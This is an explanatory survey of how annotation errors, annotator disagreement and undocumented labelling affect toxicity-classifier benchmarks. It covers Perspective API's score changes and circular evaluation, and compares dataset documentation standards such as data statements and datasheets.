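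Systems often share errors with test labels because the same annotators, following the same instructions, labelled the training data. If those annotators tended to mark African American English as offensive, a classifier can learn to do the same and score higher as a result. Northcutt and colleagues suspected something similar when large image classifiers lost their lead over smaller ones on corrected labels. A public benchmark's labels may also have been in a language model's training data. *HateBench* (2025), a comparison of hate speech detectors, reports that OpenAI's Moderation model scored 0.999 out of 1 on the public test HateCheck, and suggests that such results may reveal part of a closed model's training data.

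Sometimes a model helps to create the labels. *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label 53,622 French forum comments first. Its "non-toxic" label was final for about 90% of them, and a native speaker labelled the rest. GPT-4o-mini then scored highest on the benchmark, with 87% against 84% for the larger GPT-4o.

Delaval and colleagues deny that this is circular. They checked the automatic rule on 500 comments and found that it matched the human labels every time, and they argue that the models' scores differ only on the comments that a person labelled. That may be right, but separate scores for the human-labelled comments would show whether GPT-4o-mini's lead depends on its own labels.

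### When toxic comments are rare

A few wrong labels can lower measured recall, the share of toxic comments that a system finds, much more than measured accuracy. If 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic and annotators mislabel 2% of the other 900 as toxic, the benchmark has 118 toxic labels. A perfect classifier flags only the 100 toxic comments, so its measured recall is 100/118, or about 85%, while its measured accuracy is 98.2%. A user would wrongly conclude that it misses about 15% of toxic comments.

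The problem gets worse as toxicity gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, the same 2% error rate would limit a perfect classifier's measured recall to about 34%. Mislabelling toxic comments as harmless reduces precision, the share of flagged comments that have a toxic label. If annotators had mislabelled 18 of the 100 toxic comments this way, the perfect classifier's measured precision would be 82%.

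Real attacks on Wikipedia are about this rare. Wulczyn and colleagues set their classifier's threshold so that false alarms and missed attacks were equal in number on randomly sampled comments. Precision and recall were both 63%, even though the classifier flagged only 0.34% of the comments labelled harmless. Some of the apparent misses may have been labelling errors. If annotators had mislabelled one harmless comment in 300 as an attack, and the classifier had correctly not flagged those comments, these errors would account for every miss.

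Benchmark makers often include equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments to get enough toxic ones, but precision on such a benchmark does not carry over to a real site. Half the comments in the French benchmark are toxic, compared with about 4% in the training data. GPT-4o caught 99% of the benchmark's toxic comments and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, so 77% of the comments it flagged were toxic. With the same rates on a forum where 4% of comments were toxic, that share would fall to about 12%. The actual share would probably be higher, because ordinary harmless comments may be easier to recognise than those in the benchmark.

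### Comments without a single right answer

So far we have assumed that each comment has a true label. Suppose instead that 60% of a population would find a comment toxic and 40% would not. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call it toxic only about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). A system that always gave the population's majority view would be marked wrong on about 35% of such comments. Two separate panels of three would give the same label only 54% of the time.

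Tripling a panel from five annotators to fifteen raises how often it reflects the population's majority only from 68% to 79%. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite advice to use at least 12 to 15 annotators per comment, far more than most toxicity datasets have.

The rule for ties also affects the labels. According to Yue and Vance, 66% of Civil Comments have four annotators. The "at least half" rule counts a two-to-two tie as toxic, so with four annotators, a comment that 40% of people find toxic gets a toxic label 52% of the time. The number of annotators can also change a research finding. Yue and Vance measured how much more likely a reply was to be toxic if the comment it answered was toxic. The ratio was 2.39 when they used all the annotators' votes and 1.63 when they used one vote per comment.

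#### Correcting a score for disagreement

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed comparing a system's answers with individual annotators' opinions instead of a single majority label. Because people make mistakes and change their minds, the method first estimates each annotator's "primary label", the label they would give most often if they could judge the same comment afresh many times.

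Civil Comments has 100,696 repeat judgements, in which an annotator labelled the same comment again. Let *p* be the chance that a label differs from the annotator's primary label. Two labels from the same person differ when exactly one of them differs from the primary label, so annotators contradict themselves at a rate of r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, *r* was 0.291, so *p* was about 0.18.

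The researchers next corrected for the slips. Suppose six of ten annotators called a comment toxic. If *x* is the share whose primary label is toxic and *p* is the chance of a slip, then 0.6 = x(1 − p) + (1 − x)p, and *x* is about 0.65. The correction slightly enlarges the majority but leaves a large minority. They then drew ten primary labels per comment at random in the corrected proportions and scored systems against them.

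The researchers tested an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label and so scores perfectly on the ordinary test. On the corrected test, its precision was 0.774 and its recall was 0.494, so about half of the "toxic" opinions came from people whom the majority had outvoted. They also tested a real classifier, built to a popular design from the Kaggle competition. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 0.973 to 0.726. When they applied the same correction to a test about the meanings of ambiguous words, the imaginary classifier kept an accuracy of 99.7%, which suggests that the problem lies in contested questions like toxicity.

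The imaginary classifier's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could achieve, but its recall and AUC are not, although Gordon and colleagues describe all its results that way. A classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall, and the real classifier's recall of 0.499 was slightly higher than the imaginary one's. A system that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could also have a higher AUC than one that gives only yes or no answers.

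The corrected figures are also imprecise. A second way of estimating slips, which uses patterns across annotators instead of repeat judgements, raised the imaginary classifier's AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. The researchers tested the main method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, using each person's most frequent answer as the target. The correction moved accuracy 27% of the way from the uncorrected figure to the target, and AUC 36%.

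Either version requires annotator-level labels, so a user cannot apply it to the Russian comments or to the Kaggle subtypes. It also assumes that the annotators resemble the people whom the classifier will affect. Because a majority vote overrides minority groups, Gordon (2022) later proposed "jury learning", in which the developer decides which groups' labels a classifier should follow and in what proportions.

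### How many annotators could a model replace?

Wulczyn and colleagues tested how well their classifier and groups of crowdworkers could predict the majority view of ten other annotators. The classifier's AUC was 97.2 out of 100, higher than groups of three (95.5), about the same as groups of five (97.1) and lower than groups of seven (97.8).

They also measured how well the classifier ranked comments by the share of annotators who saw an attack. Its correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.65 for three annotators and 0.68 for five. The researchers concluded that running the classifier over Wikipedia was as good as having three people label every comment.

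AUC somewhat favours the classifier. Three yes/no votes can produce only four scores, so many comments tie, and AUC gives a tied pair half credit. A classifier's finely graded scores rarely tie. The comparison also covers only crowdworkers, not Wikipedia's editors. Still, "as good as three of these crowdworkers" means more to a reader than "97.2". This comparison is impossible on a benchmark with only one label per comment.

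### Does agreement set a ceiling on accuracy?

Researchers often assume that a classifier cannot agree with human labels more than human annotators agree with each other. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that inter-annotator agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Delaval and colleagues apply the same idea to a French toxicity dataset, concluding that no classifier could score above roughly 90% on it because two annotators agreed on about 90% of 500 comments.

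A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each comment has two possible answers, one of which is best, and two annotators each give the best answer 80% of the time, independently. They agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always gives the best answer agrees with each of them 80% of the time, and with the majority of a large panel of such annotators almost always. The annotators agree with each other less often because either of them can make a mistake, while the model makes none.

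*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) confirmed this with simulations. Two simulated annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training examples, and both labelled the same 100 test examples. A model trained on their labels matched them better (an average F1, which combines precision and recall, of 0.67) than they matched each other (0.58). Models could still score higher than the annotators' agreement when one annotator was stricter than the other, but scored lower when they lacked too much of the information that the annotators had used.

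Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems scoring higher than the agreement between annotators. But in the simulations, agreement correlated with the model's performance at 0.48, so low agreement is a reason to expect lower scores.

For the French data, one annotator's consistency matters more than agreement between two. The person who labelled the difficult comments gave the same answer 97–98% of the time when relabelling 500 comments. By Gordon and colleagues' formula, that implies slips in about 1% of labels, so a model that had learned this person's judgement could in principle score about 99%. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that the supposed ceiling on scores did not apply to a set of brain recordings labelled by one team, because a model can learn to copy that team's judgement. A score of 99% on the French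 benchmark would likewise show that a model had learned one person's idea of toxicity.

When each test label comes from one randomly chosen person, disagreement between people limits the score any system can reach. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, no system can match a random person's answer more than 60% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows that this limit is difficult to estimate for a whole dataset from a few votes per comment. On an offensiveness dataset with five annotators per text, a public classifier was wrong 33% of the time, and estimates of how much of that error was unavoidable ranged from 41% to 64%, depending on the method. For an emotion dataset with about three annotators per text, the estimates ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. A developer could therefore make the same classifier look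 perfect or far from perfect by choosing a different estimation method.

### Scores on other datasets

A classifier that scores high on one dataset often scores lower on another. Detoxify, an openly available classifier, was trained on Wikipedia comments. *HateBench* reports an F1 of 0.905 on that dataset's validation comments, 0.737 on its test comments, and markedly lower scores on datasets Detoxify was not trained on. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) reports a more extreme case in Portuguese, where classifiers trained on general social media missed nearly all the toxicity in comments aimed at minorities. Classifiers trained on comments about minorities also did badly on general social media.

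In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a new dataset from that of a new language. They trained a classifier on OLID, an English dataset, and tested it on English, French and Arabic posts from another dataset, MLMA. Performance fell more between OLID and the English MLMA posts than between the English MLMA posts and those in another language. They also cite a study of four English datasets in which macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points when a classifier trained on one was tested on another.

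Such a drop has several possible causes, including different topics and different definitions of offensiveness. Part of it may also come from macro F1, which depends on the share of offensive posts in the test data. For example, a classifier might catch 70% of offensive posts and correctly pass 90% of the others in every dataset. Its macro F1 would be 0.81 on data with OLID's training mix, which is about one-third offensive, but 0.63 on the English part of MLMA, where 88% of the test posts count as offensive. A user can allow for the mix by comparing the share of offensive posts caught and the share of other posts passed in each dataset. To find out whether the definitions differ, the user needs both sets of annotation guidelines.

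Classifiers sometimes transfer well to other datasets. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained classifiers on machine-generated hate speech and tested them on four datasets with different labelling schemes. The best classifier had an F1 above 0.70 on three of them. Success on several independently labelled datasets is better evidence than a high score on one, because the same labelling mistake is less likely to affect them all.

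### Rankings that change and rankings that hold

Rankings can also depend on the dataset. In the French benchmark, GPT-4o scored 84% and CamemBERT, a much smaller model trained on the benchmark's dataset, scored 81%. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, found the reverse in English, where two small models trained for the task, RoBERTa and BERT, each scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 75%. These results do not contradict each other, because the languages and the small models differ, but neither benchmark alone could establish whether small trained models are generally better than large language models at recognising toxicity.

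Atil and colleagues had students relabel texts from five earlier datasets and found the labels of one, ToxiGen, particularly noisy. ToxiGen's makers had generated its texts with a language model and assumed that a toxic prompt always produced a toxic text. Because they had disclosed this assumption, later users could see why some labels were wrong.

Two studies of current models found more stability. *Safety-Flag* (2026) ranked five moderation models by F1 on several benchmarks. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers left out the BeaverTails, XSTest or Ethics benchmark, and in 92% of trials with only 50 items per benchmark. It is therefore unlikely to be due to chance or to one unusual benchmark. But the researchers used the same labels throughout, so these checks would not reveal an error common to all the benchmarks.

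*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied the labels by giving a language model 12 versions of the instructions for judging whether responses from six models were harmful. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every version, while those in the middle changed places. The ranking was much more stable than the scores. For prompts about copyright, the share of responses judged harmful varied by almost 40 percentage points.

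### What imperfect labels are still good for

The case for continuing to use undocumented data is strongest for training. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, most comments that resemble "you're an idiot" are still labeled toxic, and a classifier can learn the pattern. Wulczyn and colleagues trained a classifier on labels from annotators whose agreement had an alpha of only 0.45, and it still predicted the majority label better than three of them could. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a small moderation model as robust to label noise and attributes this to its making a single decision about the whole text. But a classifier learns consistent errors as readily as correct labels, so developers still need some comments with trustworthy labels to test it on.

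A system with a large lead can also remain ahead when some labels are wrong. Correcting one label can lower the leading system's score by one item and raise its rival's by one, so if 10% of labels are wrong, corrections can reduce a lead by at most 20 percentage points. A system with a 30-point lead would therefore stay ahead wherever the errors fell. For the Russian comments, Smetanin's annotators disagreed with about 14% of the original labels they checked. If all of those labels were wrong and the unchecked labels were no less accurate, a system leading by more than about 28 points would stay ahead.

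A user can often check a smaller gap in accuracy between two systems by relabeling only part of the test set, because the gap depends only on the comments that the systems classify differently. If they disagree on 80 of 1,000 comments, the user can write guidelines and have several people relabel those 80 without seeing the systems' answers. The user can then see which system better fits the new guidelines, whatever the old ones were.

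A system that agrees closely with the labels can still be unsafe for some kinds of research. Yue and Vance calculated what a system could report about news comments if it flagged as many as the crowd did and agreed with the crowd at a kappa of 0.9. Depending on where its few disagreements with the crowd fell, it could show toxicity rising by 1.65 percentage points with each level of replies or falling by 1.30. The crowd's labels show a fall of 0.12.

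### Claims that an undocumented benchmark can support

The table assumes that a user has one label per comment and no annotation record.

| Claim | Does the benchmark support it? | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system matched 86% of this dataset's labels | Yes | Nothing |
| The system is right about toxicity 86% of the time | No | New labels for a random sample, under known guidelines |
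| System A matches these guidelines better than system B, given a 30-point lead | Yes, if fewer than 15% of labels are wrong | A rough upper limit on the error rate |
| System A is better than system B, given a two-point lead | No | New labels for the comments on which they differ |
| The classifier misses 15% of toxic comments | No | A check of the comments labelled toxic that it did not flag, and of a sample labelled harmless |
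| The classifier is as good as a human annotator | No | Several people's separate labels for each comment |
| The classifier has reached the highest possible score | No | Many annotators per comment, and even then only a range |
| A moderation model will work on a particular site | No | Recent comments from that site, labelled under its rules |
| A new language model recognises toxicity better than its predecessor | Not from a higher score alone | Newly labelled comments that neither model has seen |
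| Language models are better than small trained classifiers at recognising toxicity | No | The same systems tested on several independently labelled datasets |
| Toxicity is more common in one part of a conversation than another, according to a model's labels | No | Human labels from each part of the conversation |

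## What happened when research relied on Perspective API, whose annotation was undocumented?

Perspective API let researchers score any text for toxicity without hiring annotators. Jigsaw trained this classifier on human labels and launched it in 2017 as a free web service. A program sends it a comment and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. The service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021 (Jigsaw, 2021), and it came to cover 18 languages. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026.

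Perspective scores are easy to misread. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, explain that a score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the tool's use in research, reports that Jigsaw set the scale using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. The same score therefore means something different on a real site, where the share of toxic comments differs. If 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in the balanced dataset are toxic, only about 14% of comments with that score would be toxic on a forum where 4% of all comments are.

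### How researchers used the scores

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers tested it or compared it with other systems as a baseline. Another 61 papers used it to score the output of language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions and 29 to filter training text. The other 18 criticised the tool. In total, 140 papers relied on Perspective's scores to measure or filter text, so any errors in those scores affected their findings.

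The total is probably too low because the reviewers could not obtain the full text of 57 candidate papers. The split between uses is also approximate. One person sorted the papers, and a language model given the same excerpts chose the same category 80% of the time. The reviewers reconsidered the disputed papers and changed three labels.

Perspective was free and fast, and Google backed it. In realistic tests, it detected hate speech better than academic models did, though still poorly. Benchmarks then made it hard to avoid, because anyone who wanted to compare a new model with their published results needed Perspective. RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them with toxic text, came with Perspective scores. HELM, a regularly updated comparison of language models, also used the tool.

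Some researchers used toxicity scores to study hate speech or political incivility, though neither is the same as toxicity. In one test on tweets by members of the US Congress, no score threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 against human judgements of incivility. Better annotation records would not have prevented this misuse, because Jigsaw's definition of toxicity was already public.

### What Jigsaw published about the annotation

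Rieder and Skop reconstructed how the early English labels were made from interviews, web pages and code repositories. Crowdflower workers who had passed a test rated comments, including some from Wikipedia, on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the surrounding conversation. Their instructions contained eight examples. Some of these details may belong to another task, because Rieder and Skop cite the study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, which asked a different question.

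Much less is known about the later data. Rieder and Skop never established exactly what the training set contained, and they found no information about data or partners for languages other than English, French and Spanish. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes 38 million training records drawn from comments that clients had sent to the service. The comments were "translated to multiple languages" and "exclusively labeled offline by human annotators". This wording leaves open whether the annotators read the original comments or translations, and translation can make an insult milder or harsher.

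Hartmann and colleagues write that Perspective API's annotation process, including the annotators' demographics and the labelling procedures, was undocumented. This seems fair for the later labels but is too broad for the early English ones, whose instructions are public.

The published instructions also differ from the public definition. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The annotators' instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", which Hartmann and colleagues read as accepting either condition. If an annotator found the comment that ends with "Lazy" rude but doubted that any editor would leave over it, the comment would be toxic under the instructions but not under the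 public definition. The same would be true of a polite remark such as "Perhaps editing isn't for you" if it seemed likely to drive someone away.

The word "otherwise" could also mean that Jigsaw considered rude comments likely to make people leave. On either reading, the annotators' category was broader than the one described to users. Counting the affected labels would require separate answers on whether each comment was rude and whether it was likely to make people leave.

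### Biases without a known cause

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective and four other commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many replies that challenged hate and too many slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed, but missed hate expressed in coded language.

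Outsiders can measure such biases by sending texts to the service, but they need to know about the training data and its annotation to explain the biases. A 2021 study found that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A plausible explanation is that the classifier was trained on hardly any Hindi, which is missing from the languages that Rieder and Skop listed that year.

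Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and this is harder to explain because Jigsaw did support German. The German annotators may have been stricter, their guidelines may have differed from the English ones, or the training comments may have come from unusually hostile discussions. Depending on the cause, the remedy would be new annotators, new guidelines or a better sample of comments. As Hartmann and colleagues point out about similar biases, nobody outside Jigsaw can establish which cause applies.

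Jigsaw could trace one bias in Perspective because it had the training data. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a training page for developers, Jigsaw had audited the labels for accuracy before users reported the problem. A second audit found that most training comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were correctly labeled toxic. The data contained too few harmless comments with the same terms, so the classifier had learned to associate the terms themselves with toxicity.

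Jigsaw listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles that contained them to the training data as harmless examples, since new labels would not have fixed this problem.

In its account, Google does not say who the auditors were or what standard they used to judge the labels correct, so the auditors may have shared the annotators' blind spots. Goyal and colleagues, who included Jigsaw staff, later found that annotators from the groups mentioned in comments sometimes rated those comments differently than other annotators did. Sampling is still a convincing explanation for the bias against "I am a gay man", because the bias would appear even if every label were right.

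The same explanation may not hold for African American English, which Perspective also flags too often. In the experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues, people called fewer tweets in that dialect offensive when they knew the dialect, so the labels may be part of the problem.

### Scores that changed without notice

For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023. The scores had changed since 2020, even though the texts were the same.

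| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts (score above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average toxicity of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the net fall calculated from the published counts is 46%.

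The researchers also rescored the outputs of the 37 language models then in HELM, which had been running for about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for only 13 models, but because the models' shares were so close, this produced 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The ranks of the least toxic models hardly changed.

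Outdated scores also distorted comparisons between methods for making language models less toxic. The developers of one method, UDDIA, had copied the scores of rival methods from an older paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same UDDIA outputs, its expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 outputs for each prompt, averaged across prompts) fell from 0.332 to 0.236. They also rescored the rival methods, and UDDIA compared less favourably with them than before.

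Even researchers who rescored all their outputs could be misled if they kept the 2020 division into toxic and non-toxic prompts. Many prompts in the toxic group no longer counted as toxic, so the group was an easier test than its label suggested. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the language models they tested scored as more toxic, especially on toxic prompts.

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain the classifier, since slurs change and users had reported biases. But it did not let users choose an older version, and it warned them that it could not announce every update. Users could have detected the changes from a version number on each score, even with no information about the annotators, but not from a complete annotation record for the 2020 classifier.

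Annotation records would help researchers judge whether the newer scores are better. The number of prompts scored as toxic may have dropped because Jigsaw removed false alarms or because the classifier now misses more toxicity. Researchers could investigate by having people label the prompts that changed category, but they would need each version's annotation guidelines to find out whether Jigsaw had also changed what it counted as toxic.

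### Circular evaluation

Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data, and researchers then used it to measure how toxic the resulting language models were. Others trained models on Perspective's scores and evaluated them with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular because the same errors affect the training and the test.

Suppose a language model produces 1,000 texts. Sixty are openly abusive, 40 are insults in polite language, and 50 are harmless but written in a dialect that Perspective wrongly flags. Perspective flags the abusive texts and the dialect texts but misses the polite insults, so it counts 110 toxic texts when there are 100. The developers filter the training data with Perspective and train the model again. It now produces 10 openly abusive texts, the same 40 polite insults and 10 harmless texts in the dialect. Perspective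 flags 20 texts, an apparent improvement of 82%, but the number of toxic texts has only halved, from 100 to 50. The apparent improvement also counts the drop in harmless dialect texts, from 50 to 10, as progress.

It is unknown how much the self-reinforcing loop matters in practice, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for it is qualitative. The loop would exist even if Jigsaw had documented every annotator and numbered every version of Perspective. To avoid it, developers need test labels from people whose judgements were not used to build Perspective. Many human-labelled benchmarks don't meet this condition because their toxicity labels come from Jigsaw's own annotation scheme.

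### Jigsaw's openness

Critics could find many of these faults only because Jigsaw published so much. It released large datasets, some with individual judgements. Its toxicity classifier was one of two worked examples in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed short, standard documents describing a model's purpose and performance. Jigsaw also published its findings about identity terms and ran a public competition to reduce the bias.

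Lees and colleagues reported a similar fault in the newer classifier, though few companies publish such results about a product they are launching. For certain Japanese and Korean words meaning "homosexual", harmless test sentences containing the word scored at least as high as toxic sentences without it in about half of comparisons or more.

Hartmann and colleagues accept that the amount of criticism Perspective received does not show that it was worse than competitors that nobody can inspect. But Jigsaw's openness did not extend to the annotation of its later training data, although it understood why such records matter. Its *Research* page lists a framework for documenting dataset makers' decisions, including how they choose annotators.

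### Ten requirements for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for any tool that takes Perspective's place, each based on something that went wrong.

| Requirement | What the replacement should do | What went wrong with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | give each release a version that users can cite | retraining changed published results |
| Validity | state what it measures and where that stops applying | researchers used toxicity scores to study other things |
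| Contextuality | consider the speaker, the target and earlier comments | it scored each text alone |
| Uncertainty | return scores that reflect how far people agree | scores reflected the model's confidence |
| Multilinguality | test and report on each language separately | performance varied between languages |
| Independence | belong to no company, and not grade models trained on its labels | one company controlled it, and evaluation became circular |
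| Transparency | open its weights, training data and annotation records to auditors | outsiders could not trace biases |
| Legitimacy | define toxicity with the communities affected and preserve disagreement | combined labels hid disagreement |
| Accountability | undergo regular outside audits and publish the corrections | systematic errors went unnoticed |
| Sustainability | have several funders | the service ends when Google withdraws |

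Annotation records are central to the transparency requirement, and the requirements on uncertainty and legitimacy also depend on keeping each annotator's judgements. The other seven concern different failures. Hartmann and colleagues have not tested any tool built to this list, and they note that some of its requirements conflict, because recording more about speakers and annotators puts their privacy at greater risk.

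They also argue that no existing classifier is both reproducible and clear about what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service has the same weakness as Perspective, because the model behind the name "latest" can change. Detoxify is open, but its developers trained it on Jigsaw's Kaggle datasets, so it inherits the gaps in their annotation records. Their claim seems too harsh on open models that take a written definition of harmful content as input, because a researcher can save the model and the definition together and use both again years later.

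### The shutdown

Rieder and Skop asked in 2021 what would happen if Google stopped the Perspective project. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing Perspective, and offers users no direct help in moving to another service. From January 2027, researchers will be unable to use Perspective to recompute published scores or score new texts.

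Hartmann and colleagues archived some of Perspective's scores. Between May and August 2026, they used the service to score 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets and benchmarks. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. Perspective does not disclose its model version, so the archive records the date of each score instead. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but they cannot recover the scores that earlier versions would have given.

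The archive also contains nothing about how the annotators worked. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore asked Jigsaw to release its annotation guidelines, the model versions for each language and the remaining score distributions. The early English instructions are already public, so the guidelines for other languages and later rounds of annotation would be the most useful. Jigsaw may not have the right to publish comments from newspapers and other clients, but it could release guidelines and a summary of the annotators' backgrounds without them. Jigsaw did not offer to release guidelines in its shutdown notice, which came before the request, and it does not appear to have replied publicly by early December 2026.

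## What do documentation standards ask for, and how often are they followed?

Researchers began proposing standard forms for documenting datasets in 2018, a few months after Kaggle opened its competition with Wikipedia comments. Together, the first two proposals cover annotators' backgrounds and pay, but neither includes a specific request for the annotation guidelines or a measure of agreement between annotators. Surveys suggest that most dataset makers report agreement, fewer than half describe their annotators, and very few mention pay. Conferences and hosting sites prompt makers for some of this information, but they can accept a dataset without it.

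### What the main proposals ask about annotation

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement explaining why the makers chose the texts, which varieties of language the texts contain, and who wrote and annotated them. The entry on annotators should give their age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training, and should also cover the people who wrote the annotation guidelines. The form has no field for pay, the guidelines themselves or agreement between annotators.

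Bender and Friedman wanted papers that introduce datasets to say more about the annotators. They thought these papers usually discussed the annotation process carefully but described the annotators only as experts or crowdworkers. This was too generous about how well abusive language papers documented the process, since Vidgen and Derczynski later found many datasets without published guidelines.

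*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) models dataset documentation on the sheets that list an electronic component's operating characteristics and test results. Its questions cover a dataset from its purpose to its maintenance. They include who took part in collecting the data, such as students, crowdworkers or contractors, and how much they earned. Read strictly, this covers the people who gathered the comments and not necessarily those who labelled them. Dataset makers should also describe any cleaning or labelling. A maker could answer both questions by writing that crowdworkers on $10 an hour marked each comment as toxic or not, and a user would still not know what those workers took "toxic" to mean.

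Advice specific to abusive language goes further. *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023), a review of Arabic datasets, reports that Vidgen and Derczynski recommend publishing the guidelines alongside the data. They do not regard low agreement as a fault in itself, because the task is so subjective. *Content Moderation in Online Platforms* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2024) reports that Vidgen and Derczynski also called for detailed demographic information, having found little systematic information about annotators in existing datasets.

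Two more proposals followed in 2022. Data Cards, by Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, is a long template for describing a whole dataset, including its annotators and their task. CrowdWorkSheets, by Díaz and colleagues, deals only with annotation and has the most detailed questions about it.

| Proposal | Annotators' identity | Pay | Guidelines | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements (2018) | age, gender, ethnicity, native language, class and training | no field | no field | no field |
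| Datasheets (2018) | type of worker | amount | only within a general description of labelling | no question, though one covers errors and noise |
| Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) | detailed demographics | financial support for annotators | publish them with the data | low agreement is not a fault in itself |
| CrowdWorkSheets (2022) | demographics of the group, where known | amount, and any pay standard the makers applied | exact instructions | patterns of disagreement |

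Even a record of the exact instructions does not show how annotators applied them. Barbarestani and colleagues labelled 209 Reddit comments themselves, using the same instructions to mark every inappropriate word. Two of them followed the instructions strictly and ignored context, while the third considered whether the writer meant to offend. The strict annotators marked 167 and 201 words, and the third marked 310, partly because the third included whole phrases. Kappa was 0.81 between the two strict annotators but only 0.57 to 0.59 between either of them and the third.

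### The revised data statement

McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) expanded the original data statement form in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. The entry on annotators now includes how many there were, how well they knew the language of the texts and when they did the work. Dataset makers should also number each version of the dataset and of its data statement.

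If software produced some of the labels, the dataset's makers should describe, as far as they can, the people who produced the software's training data. They can rarely do this if they used a commercial language model, because the company that trained it is unlikely to have published the details.

In their guide, McMillan-Major and Bender tell dataset makers to report demographics for the dataset as a whole and not to attach them to individual annotators. This protects annotators' privacy but rules out tests for differences between groups of annotators, such as the one Munro proposed for the Wikipedia comments. A user can run that test only because the Wikipedia release links each worker's traits to their judgements.

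The guide's rule on copied data could also lose information. In 2018, Bender and Friedman wanted anyone building on an existing dataset to attach its full data statement as an appendix. The 2024 guide tells them to link only to the immediate source. The Hugging Face card that links only to Kaggle would satisfy that rule, although the individual toxicity judgements are on Figshare. But the guide also says a data statement should contain enough detail to make sense if its links break.

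### A data statement for a hate speech dataset

Bender and Friedman tried their form on about 19,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had collected for research on hate speech. Two groups had labelled the tweets. The first was 1,065 workers from Crowdflower, the platform that also supplied annotators for the Wikipedia comments. Only these workers' countries were known, mainly in Europe and the Americas.

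The second group was 16 experts, recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which studies how sexism combines with racism and other kinds of prejudice. Thirteen were women and three were men, all aged between 20 and 40, and 11 described themselves as white Europeans. Only one was a native English speaker, and that person was also a native speaker of Danish. A dataset user who read only that "experts" labelled the tweets would not know that nearly all of them were working in a second language.

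A correct entry can still mislead. The data statement reports more than 1,500 Twitter accounts in the collection, but this appears to be the dataset in which about three people wrote most of the sexist and racist posts. The form covered how many people wrote the texts but not how the texts were divided among them.

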